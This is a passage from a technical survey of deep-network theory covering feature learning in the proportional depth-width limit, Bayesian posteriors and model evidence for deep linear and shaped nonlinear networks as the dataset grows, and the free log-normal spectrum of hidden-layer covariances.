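The maximal-update rule for width (μP) requires every weight matrix to change enough to noticeably affect the neurons it feeds. In a network of $d$ layers whose contributions add up, the change in one matrix should shift each neuron above it by about $1/d$. Li's scaling makes the change too small, because the change in $W_\ell$ shifts each neuron in layer $\ell+1$ by only about $1/(d\sqrt n)$. Even if the shifts from all $d$ layers lined up perfectly, each neuron would move by only about $1/\sqrt n$, which vanishes as the network grows.

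Yet $V$, the mean squared change of a neuron, has a positive limit, because later layers amplify the changes. A fixed vector that passes through $k$ random layers keeps its squared length on average. A weight update, however, shifts the activations along the backward signal $g$, which has already passed back through the same $k$ matrices and so tends to point in the directions they stretch most. Going forward through them, its squared length grows by a factor of about $k+1$, as long as $k$ is well below $n$. When $k$ is of order $n$, this amplification makes up for the missing factor of $\sqrt n$ in the size of the shift.

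Raising the learning rate by $\sqrt n$ would satisfy the maximal-update test, but the output would change by an amount that grows with the network. Li argues that $\eta/d$ is the largest learning rate for which the updates to the covariance don't diverge. He proposes judging feature learning by how much the kernels change, since they may change by a finite amount even when individual weights change very little. By that measure, feature learning occurs in the proportional limit for every fixed $\tau>0$. Each step still produces little learning when $\tau$ is small, whereas μP allows changes of order 1 at any depth.

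### From one step to a training run

Such a limit could allow hyperparameters to transfer between networks of different sizes. Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, scaled down the residual branches so that hyperparameters would transfer across depth as well as width. If the proportional limit describes training well, the best value of $\eta$ should carry over between networks with the same $\tau$, without any change to the branches.

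There is little evidence for this so far. Li's slides include one plot of transfer in the proportional limit, labeled preliminary, with no written description of the experiment. Mukherjee's November 2025 notes list the underlying paper as in progress, and it appears not to have been published by early December 2026. Li lists comparisons with μP and CompleteP, and an extension to shaped transformers, as future work.

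The equations cover one step, which may be most of the training for a single example. With $\eta$ near 1, the network nearly reaches its target in one step, so its kernel has changed by a relative amount of order $\tau$ by the time the example is learned. A realistic dataset takes many steps, because some combinations of examples have a much smaller kernel than others and the network learns them slowly. A one-step calculation can't determine whether the changes in the kernel accumulate or cancel over those steps. Li expects that the argument can be repeated for any finite number of steps.

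Zhang and Hayou proved limits that cover every fixed number of steps for linear residual networks with branches of strength $1/\sqrt d$. Without clipping, a few exceptional networks dominated their averages, and the same caution applies to the averages in Hanin and Nica's formulas at large $\tau$. At $\tau=0.01$ the averages describe typical networks well, but the predicted change per step is only about 1%.

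## Bayesian learning when the dataset grows too

Bayesian inference starts from the functions that a network computes with random weights, assigns higher probability to those that fit the data, and averages their predictions. Knowing the network's limiting prior therefore makes it possible to work out what the network learns without following gradient descent. But the limiting priors described so far hold for a fixed set of inputs. When the number of training examples $P$ grows with the network, depth starts to matter when $d/n$ is still much smaller than 1, and its effect depends on $dP/n$.

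### Posterior and evidence

Take a network with one output $f$ and training examples $(x^\mu,y^\mu)$ for $\mu=1,\dots,P$. Assume that each label equals the output plus Gaussian noise of variance $1/\beta$. Each random network then receives a weight proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac\beta2\sum_{\mu=1}^P\big(f(x^\mu)-y^\mu\big)^2\Big).$$

The reweighted prior is the posterior, and the distribution of $f(x)$ under it is the prediction for a new input $x$. As $\beta\to\infty$, the posterior concentrates on networks that fit every label exactly.

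The average of these weights over the prior, multiplied by the right constant, is the model evidence. It is the probability of the labels under an architecture's prior, so it is higher when random functions from that prior resemble the data more often. Statisticians use it to choose between models without a test set, although the model with the most evidence need not be the most accurate on new data.

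Given the $P\times P$ covariance matrix $\Phi$ of the last hidden layer, the outputs on the training inputs are Gaussian, so the log-probability of the label vector $Y$ is

$$-\tfrac12\,Y^\top\big(\Phi+\tfrac1\beta I\big)^{-1}Y-\tfrac12\log\det\big(\Phi+\tfrac1\beta I\big)+\text{constant}.$$

At infinite width and fixed depth, $\Phi$ is a kernel that does not depend on the data, and Bayesian prediction is a kernel method. If $\Phi$ is random, conditioning on the labels changes which values of $\Phi$ are probable. The network then learns its kernel from the data, which is the Bayesian form of feature learning.

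### Why the number of examples multiplies the ratio

A deep linear network with one output shows how $P$ enters. Its prior is a Gaussian linear function multiplied by $\sqrt Q$, where $\log Q$ has mean $-\tau$ and variance $2\tau$ in the proportional limit. Let $\Phi_0$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, and define

$$\nu=\frac1P\,Y^\top\Phi_0^{-1}Y .$$

This number compares the size of the labels with what the prior expects at $Q=1$. If $\nu=1$, the labels are about as large as expected, and if $\nu=4$ they are about twice as large. For networks that fit the labels exactly, the log-probability of the labels given $Q$ is

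$$-\frac P2\Big(\log Q+\frac\nu Q\Big)+\text{constant}.$$

This is largest at $Q=\nu$, where its second derivative with respect to $\log Q$ is $-P/2$. So the data measure $\log Q$ with an error of variance $2/P$, while the prior allows it a variance of $2\tau$. The prior variance divided by the error variance is

$$\Lambda=P\,\tau=\frac{dP}{n}.$$

When $\Lambda$ is small, the prior holds $Q$ close to 1 whatever the labels are. When $\Lambda$ is large, the labels decide $Q$.

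Hanin and Jiang (2026), in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, derive the same scale from the noise in the whole covariance matrix. Over $d$ layers, each entry of $\Phi$ changes by about $\sqrt\tau$. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric $P\times P$ matrix of independent noise is about $2\sqrt P$ times the size of a typical entry, so in some directions the noise changes $\Phi$ by a relative amount of order $\sqrt{P\tau}$. This amount is already of order 1 when $d/n$ is about $1/P$.

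A network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons has $\tau=0.01$, so infinite-width theory describes its output on any one input well. But with 100 training examples, $\Lambda$ is 1.

### Exact results for deep linear networks

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, solved the linear case exactly. For any depth, widths and training set, they write the posterior and the evidence in terms of Meijer-G functions, a family of special functions defined by integrals of products of gamma functions. They assume one output, Gaussian weights, an exact fit to the labels, and no more examples than input dimensions. The last condition rules out most standard datasets, such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each.

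At every depth and width, the posterior mean is the prediction of the minimum-norm linear function that fits the labels. Depth affects only the uncertainty. If $x_\perp$ is the part of a new input that lies outside the span of the training inputs, the variance of the prediction is $|x_\perp|^2/n_{\text{in}}$ times the posterior mean of $Q$. A network with no hidden layer has $Q=1$ and learns nothing about directions absent from the data. In a deeper network, the size of the labels affects the variance in those directions, because $Q$ scales the whole function.

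Hanin and Zlokapa then let $d$, $n$, $P$ and the input dimension grow with $dP/n$ fixed, while $d/n$ and $P/n$ go to zero. In this limit $Q$ settles at a single value,

$$Q=e^{\Lambda t},\qquad\text{where } t \text{ solves}\quad (1+t)\,e^{\Lambda t}=\nu .$$

The log-normal prior gives the same equation. With $u=\log Q$, the posterior is largest where

$$-\frac P2\big(u+\nu e^{-u}\big)-\frac{u^2}{4\tau}$$

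is largest. Setting the derivative to zero and writing $u=\Lambda t$ gives the condition on $t$.

The table shows what happens when the labels are twice as large as the prior expects, so that $\nu=4$.

| $dP/n$ | Posterior value of $Q$ | Gain in log-evidence per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2.22 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 3.55 | 0.76 |
| $\infty$ | 4 | 0.81 |

The log-evidence rises with $\Lambda$ at the rate $Pt^2/4$, which is zero only when $\nu=1$. With 100 examples, increasing $\Lambda$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the evidence by about $e^{54}$.

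A shallow network can reach the same posterior if the variance of its weights is set to $\nu^{1/(d+1)}$ instead of 1, but choosing that variance requires looking at the labels first. A deep network with the standard variance adapts by itself, which Hanin and Zlokapa regard as a principled reason to prefer depth. This advantage is narrow, because the network learns only one number, the overall scale of the function, and a linear model with a broad prior on its scale would learn it too.

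If $d$, $n$ and $P$ all grow in proportion, $\Lambda$ goes to infinity and $Q$ tends to $\nu$. The evidence is then higher than at any fixed depth by a factor exponential in the width, unless $\nu=1$ or someone has tuned the weight variance. Among networks of different $\tau$ the evidence varies only by a factor of order 1. It is proportional to the prior density of $\log Q$ at $\log\nu$, which is largest at

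$$\tau=\sqrt{1+(\log\nu)^2}-1 .$$

This is 0.71 for $\nu=4$ and 0 for $\nu=1$.

Hanin and Zlokapa also give a heuristic reason for the combination $dP/n$. After $d$ random layers, only about $n/d$ directions of the signal have not shrunk to nearly zero. They treat $n/d$ as the number of degrees of freedom in the prior and $P$ as the number in the data, so $dP/n$ is the ratio of data to prior. When the layers have different widths $n_\ell$, the sum of $1/n_\ell$ replaces $d/n$.

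### Writing the posterior through the covariance SDE

Hanin and Jiang extend the analysis to shaped nonlinear networks. They begin by rewriting each example's weight as an integral over a new variable $p$:

$$e^{-\frac\beta2(f-y)^2}\;\propto\;\int e^{-p^2/2\beta}\,e^{-ip(f-y)}\,dp .$$

The output $f$ now appears in the exponent without a square, so averaging over the Gaussian weights of the last layer is easy. Each of the $P$ training examples has its own $p$, and a further variable $\kappa$ does the same job for a test input. Collecting them all in a vector $v=(p_1,\dots,p_P,\kappa)$ gives the partition function

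$$Z(\kappa)=\int \exp\Big(-\frac{|p|^2}{2\beta}+i\,p^\top Y\Big)\;\mathbb E\Big[e^{-\frac12 v^\top\Phi v}\Big]\,dp ,$$

where $\Phi$ now includes the test input. $Z(0)$ is the evidence up to a constant. The ratio $Z(\kappa)/Z(0)$ is the posterior average of $e^{-i\kappa f(x)}$, which determines the whole distribution of the prediction.

The hidden layers enter only through the expectation over $\Phi$, and the covariance SDE for shaped networks supplies it. Along the layers, the number $s_t=v^\top\Phi_t v$ obeys

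$$ds_t=\sqrt2\,s_t\,dB_t+a\,v^\top b(\Phi_t)\,v\,dt ,$$

where $b$ is the drift due to the activation function and $a$ sets its strength. In a linear network the drift is absent, and $s_t$ is its starting value times the same log-normal factor as $Q$. That is why one random number was enough there, even though $\Phi$ has $P(P+1)/2$ random entries. With a drift, $s_t$ depends on the rest of $\Phi_t$, and the expectation has no known closed form.

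The SDE runs only until $\tau=\Lambda/P$, which shrinks as the dataset grows. An activation function shaped at the usual rate $1/\sqrt n$ would have no effect in so short a time. Hanin and Jiang therefore use the stronger bend $\sqrt{cP/n}$, where $c$ is a constant, so the total drift over the network is $c\Lambda$. At fixed $\Lambda$ this bend is of order $1/\sqrt d$, the same rate that keeps a shaped network useful at infinite width.

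They first hold $P$ fixed, let depth and width grow with $d/n\to\Lambda/P$, and prove that the partition function of the network converges to that of the SDE. They then let $P$ grow. Earlier work suggests that the result is the same when depth, width and $P$ grow together, but they have no proof of it. Their conclusions for large $P$ also need inputs that are not close to linearly dependent, so that no eigenvalue of $\Phi_0$ is very large or very small.

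### Which data favour depth

For small $\Lambda$, Hanin and Jiang find that the effects of noise and the activation function add. The log-partition function changes with $\Lambda$ at the rate for a linear network plus $c$ times the rate that the activation function alone would produce at infinite width.

The noise term never lowers the evidence at leading order in $P$, but the activation function can. The clearest case has nearly orthogonal inputs, all of squared size 1, and labels without noise. Then $\nu$ is the mean squared label. Let $S=(\sum_\mu y^\mu)^2/P$. For a shaped ReLU with slope constants $c_+$ and $c_-$, greater depth raises the evidence exactly when

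$$\frac{(\nu-1)^2}{4}+\frac{c\,(c_+-c_-)^2}{4\pi}\,(S-\nu)\;\ge\;0 .$$

The bend in a ReLU makes the activations for different inputs more similar, so a deeper network gives higher prior probability to labels that agree in sign. $S$ measures this agreement. For independent labels with mean zero, $S$ equals $\nu$ on average. It is smaller when positive and negative labels balance more evenly than they would by chance.

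Suppose half the labels are $+1$ and half are $-1$. Then $\nu=1$ and $S=0$, and any bend makes depth a disadvantage. With labels of $\pm\sqrt2$ instead, $\nu=2$, and depth helps as long as $c\,(c_+-c_-)^2$ is below about 1.57, because the benefit of learning the scale then outweighs the harm from a prior that favors the wrong pattern of signs.

For smooth activation functions, the factor in front of $S-\nu$ is $c\,\varphi''(0)^2/8$. It vanishes for tanh, which leaves correlations alone. But tanh pulls the size of every signal towards 1, and that matters when the inputs have some other squared size $r$. With $\nu$ now the mean squared label divided by $r$, the condition for tanh becomes

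$$\frac{(\nu-1)^2}{4}\;\ge\;c\,(r-1)(\nu-1).$$

Large inputs with small labels, or small inputs with large labels, always favour depth here, because fitting these labels requires the change of scale that tanh provides.

Hanin and Jiang also prove that the effect of adding one layer to a wide finite network converges to $P/n$ times the derivative along the SDE. For a linear network with 10,000 neurons per layer, 100 examples and $\nu=4$, each of the first extra layers multiplies the evidence by about 9.

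To first order in $\Lambda$ and without label noise, the prediction for a new input is again Gaussian and equals that of a kernel method. The kernel starts from the features that the activation function would give at infinite width. It keeps the part of a new input's features that lies in the span of the training features, and multiplies the rest by

$$1+\tfrac12(\nu-1)\Lambda .$$

The finite-width noise doesn't change the mean prediction, but it multiplies the variance by about $1+(\nu-1)\Lambda$. The kernel depends on the data through the single number $\nu$, as in a linear network. For a linear network with $\nu=4$ and $\Lambda=0.1$, this first-order factor is 1.30, close to the exact 1.25. At $\Lambda=1$ it is 4, while the exact value is 2.22, so the expansion is useful only when $\Lambda$ is well below 1. The kernel reproduces the predictions but not the model evidence.

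### Data with a few dominant directions

The mean prediction can change too when the inputs are concentrated in a few directions. In *Bayesian Inference with Deep Weakly Nonlinear Networks*, Hanin and Zlokapa (2024) studied the activation function $\varphi(x)=x+\frac{\psi}{3d}x^3$ at a physicist's level of rigor. They computed the moments of $\Phi$ by rewriting the average over weights as an average over random graphs whose edges represent inner products between inputs. At each step down a layer, two edges swap endpoints with probability of order $1/n$, which accounts for the noise, and a vertex gains an extra loop with probability of order $1/d$, which accounts for the cubic term.

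When the width is much larger than both depth and dataset, this network is a kernel method with features

$$x_\psi=\Big(1-2\psi\,\frac{|x|^2}{n_{\text{in}}}\Big)^{-1/2}\frac{x}{\sqrt{n_{\text{in}}}} .$$

The activation function stretches long inputs more than short ones if $\psi$ is positive and less if $\psi$ is negative, but it does not change angles. Geometrically, it places the data on a hyperbolic surface or a sphere whose curvature depends on $\psi$.

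The first correction depends on the covariance $\Sigma$ of these features. If two different inputs typically overlap very little, the correction is the same as for a deep linear network acting on $x_\psi$. Hanin and Zlokapa explain that with so few nearly orthogonal examples, a linear rule fits the labels as well as any other, so the data do not favor a nonlinear one.

For data with a strongly uneven spectrum, the posterior again matches a data-dependent kernel, but now one that multiplies each feature vector by

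$$1+C_\psi\,\Lambda\;x_\psi^\top\Sigma\,x_\psi ,$$

where $C_\psi$ is a constant that depends on $\psi$. How strongly an input counts now depends on its overlap with the directions in which the data vary most. This shifts the posterior mean, which is a richer kind of feature learning than adjusting one overall scale.

In a model where the $j$-th largest eigenvalue of the data covariance falls like $j^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha>1$, suppose the labels follow the $k$-th eigenvector. At first order, depth then raises the evidence only if $\alpha<2$ and $k$ is much smaller than $P^{1/\alpha}$. The data must therefore not be too close to low-dimensional, and the labels must follow an eigenvector with a relatively large eigenvalue.

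They also add label noise, but only for linear networks. Fitting the noisy labels exactly gives the highest evidence and the lowest generalization error, and both improve as $dP/n$ grows. The calculation only covers noise whose variance is at most of order $P^{1-\alpha}$, which vanishes as the dataset grows, so it is of little use for datasets with a fixed rate of labelling errors.

### The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix

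With one linear output, the labels reveal only the scale $Q$, but the covariance matrix as a whole changes much more. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, derived an equation for the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_P$ of $\Phi$ in a deep linear network:

$$d\lambda_i=\sqrt2\,\lambda_i\,dB_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}\,dt ,$$

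with an independent Brownian motion for each eigenvalue. The sum makes the eigenvalues repel. In every pair it pushes the larger one up and the smaller one down by equal amounts, more strongly the closer they are, so the total stays the same on average.

Each eigenvalue repels the other $P-1$, so the spectrum spreads about $P$ times faster than a single eigenvalue fluctuates, which is why the spectrum depends on $dP/n$. In the time $\tau=\Lambda/P$, the Brownian term adds a variance of only about $2\Lambda/P$ to the logarithm of each eigenvalue. This variance vanishes as $P$ grows, while the effect of the repulsion stays of order 1. The histogram of eigenvalues therefore converges to a fixed curve, even though every entry of $\Phi$ is random.

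For inputs with $\Phi_0=I$, the limit is the free log-normal law, the analogue of the log-normal for products of large random matrices. It has no simple formula for its density $\rho$, but the function

$$G(z)=\int\frac{x}{z-x}\,\rho(x)\,dx\qquad\text{satisfies}\qquad G(z)=\frac{1}{z\,e^{-\Lambda G(z)}-1}.$$

To compute the curve at a point $x$ on the real line, one picks $z$ just above $x$, starts from $G = 1/(z-1)$ and repeatedly substitutes $G$ into the right-hand side, averaging old and new values for stability. The density at $x$ is $-\operatorname{Im}G/(\pi x)$. For other well-behaved inputs, the spectrum is that of $\Phi_0$ combined with an independent, randomly rotated matrix whose eigenvalues follow this law.

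For small $\Lambda$, replacing the exponential by $1-\Lambda G$ leaves a quadratic equation, with the solution

$$\rho(x)\approx\frac{\sqrt{(x-x_-)(x_+-x)}}{2\pi\Lambda\,x^2},\qquad x_\pm=\big(\sqrt{1+\Lambda}\pm\sqrt\Lambda\big)^2 .$$

This is a Marchenko–Pastur density multiplied by $1/x$. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from a limited number of random samples. A single random layer produces such a matrix, with its $n$ neurons as the samples. At small $\Lambda$ all eigenvalues are near 1, so the factor $1/x$ hardly matters and $d$ layers of width $n$ act much like one layer of width $n/d$.

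| $dP/n$ | Range of eigenvalues, free log-normal | Range, approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 to 1.22 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 to 1.80 | 0.54 to 1.86 |
| 1 | 0.08 to 4.86 | 0.17 to 5.83 |

Li and his coauthors compared the curve with a simulated network of five layers, 10,000 neurons per layer and 200 inputs. This network has $\tau=0.0005$, so the squared signal for one input varies by only about 3% between draws. Yet $dP/n$ is 0.1, and the eigenvalues should range from about half to almost twice the infinite-width value of 1.

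They also used the spectrum to predict the error of ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients, on the features of the last hidden layer. The predictions agreed well with simulations. The test was favourable because they generated the labels from those same features. For real labels, the directions of the eigenvectors would matter as well as the eigenvalues.

The theorem lets depth and width grow before $P$, as in the work of Hanin and Jiang. It has not yet been proved for all three growing together, or for networks with activation functions, which break the symmetry that lets the eigenvalues evolve independently of their eigenvectors.

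### Few layers and many examples

$dP/n$ can also be of order 1 in a shallow network, if the number of examples is comparable to the width. The exact finite-width formula of Bassetti and colleagues shows how such a network learns. For one output, $Q$ is the chi-squared product from the deep linear case, with one factor $Q_\ell$ per layer. Multiplying the densities of these factors by the probability of the labels gives a posterior for the factors proportional to

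$$\exp\Big(-\frac n2\sum_{\ell=1}^d\big(Q_\ell-\log Q_\ell\big)-\frac P2\Big(\log Q+\frac\nu Q\Big)\Big),$$

up to terms that are negligible for large $n$ and $P$. The first part holds each factor near 1 with a strength proportional to $n$, and the second pulls their product towards $\nu$ with a strength proportional to $P$. If $P$ stays fixed as $n$ grows, the first part wins and the network learns no features. If $P/n$ tends to a constant $a$, the two balance, and every layer moves by the same amount:

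$$Q_\ell=1+at,\qquad (1+t)(1+at)^d=\nu .$$

Bassetti and colleagues use this balancing argument to recover equations that physicists had found by other methods. Hanin and Zlokapa (2022) prove the case of one output and an exact fit. So each layer of a shallow network adapts by a finite amount, while in the deep regime each layer adapts by only about $P/n$ and the changes add up over many layers.

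With $dP/n=1$ and $\nu=4$, one hidden layer gives $Q=2$, ten layers give 2.20, and the deep limit is 2.22. For the scale of the function, at least, $dP/n$ matters far more than how it is split between depth and data.

The formula of Bassetti and colleagues also covers cases in which the network learns more than a scale. With several outputs, the factors are Wishart matrices, and the network can learn from the labels that some outputs vary together. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position of an image or signal, each matrix has one row per position, and the posterior can change how much each pair of positions contributes to the kernel. With noisy labels, the learned scale changes the mean prediction too, because it affects how closely the prediction follows the labels.

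They describe another route to feature learning that needs neither depth nor a large dataset. Dividing the network's output by a further $\sqrt n$ and multiplying $\beta$ by $n$, as in mean-field theories of wide networks, gives even a fixed number of examples an influence proportional to the width. The matrices then converge to values that depend on the training data, even though $dP/n$ goes to zero.
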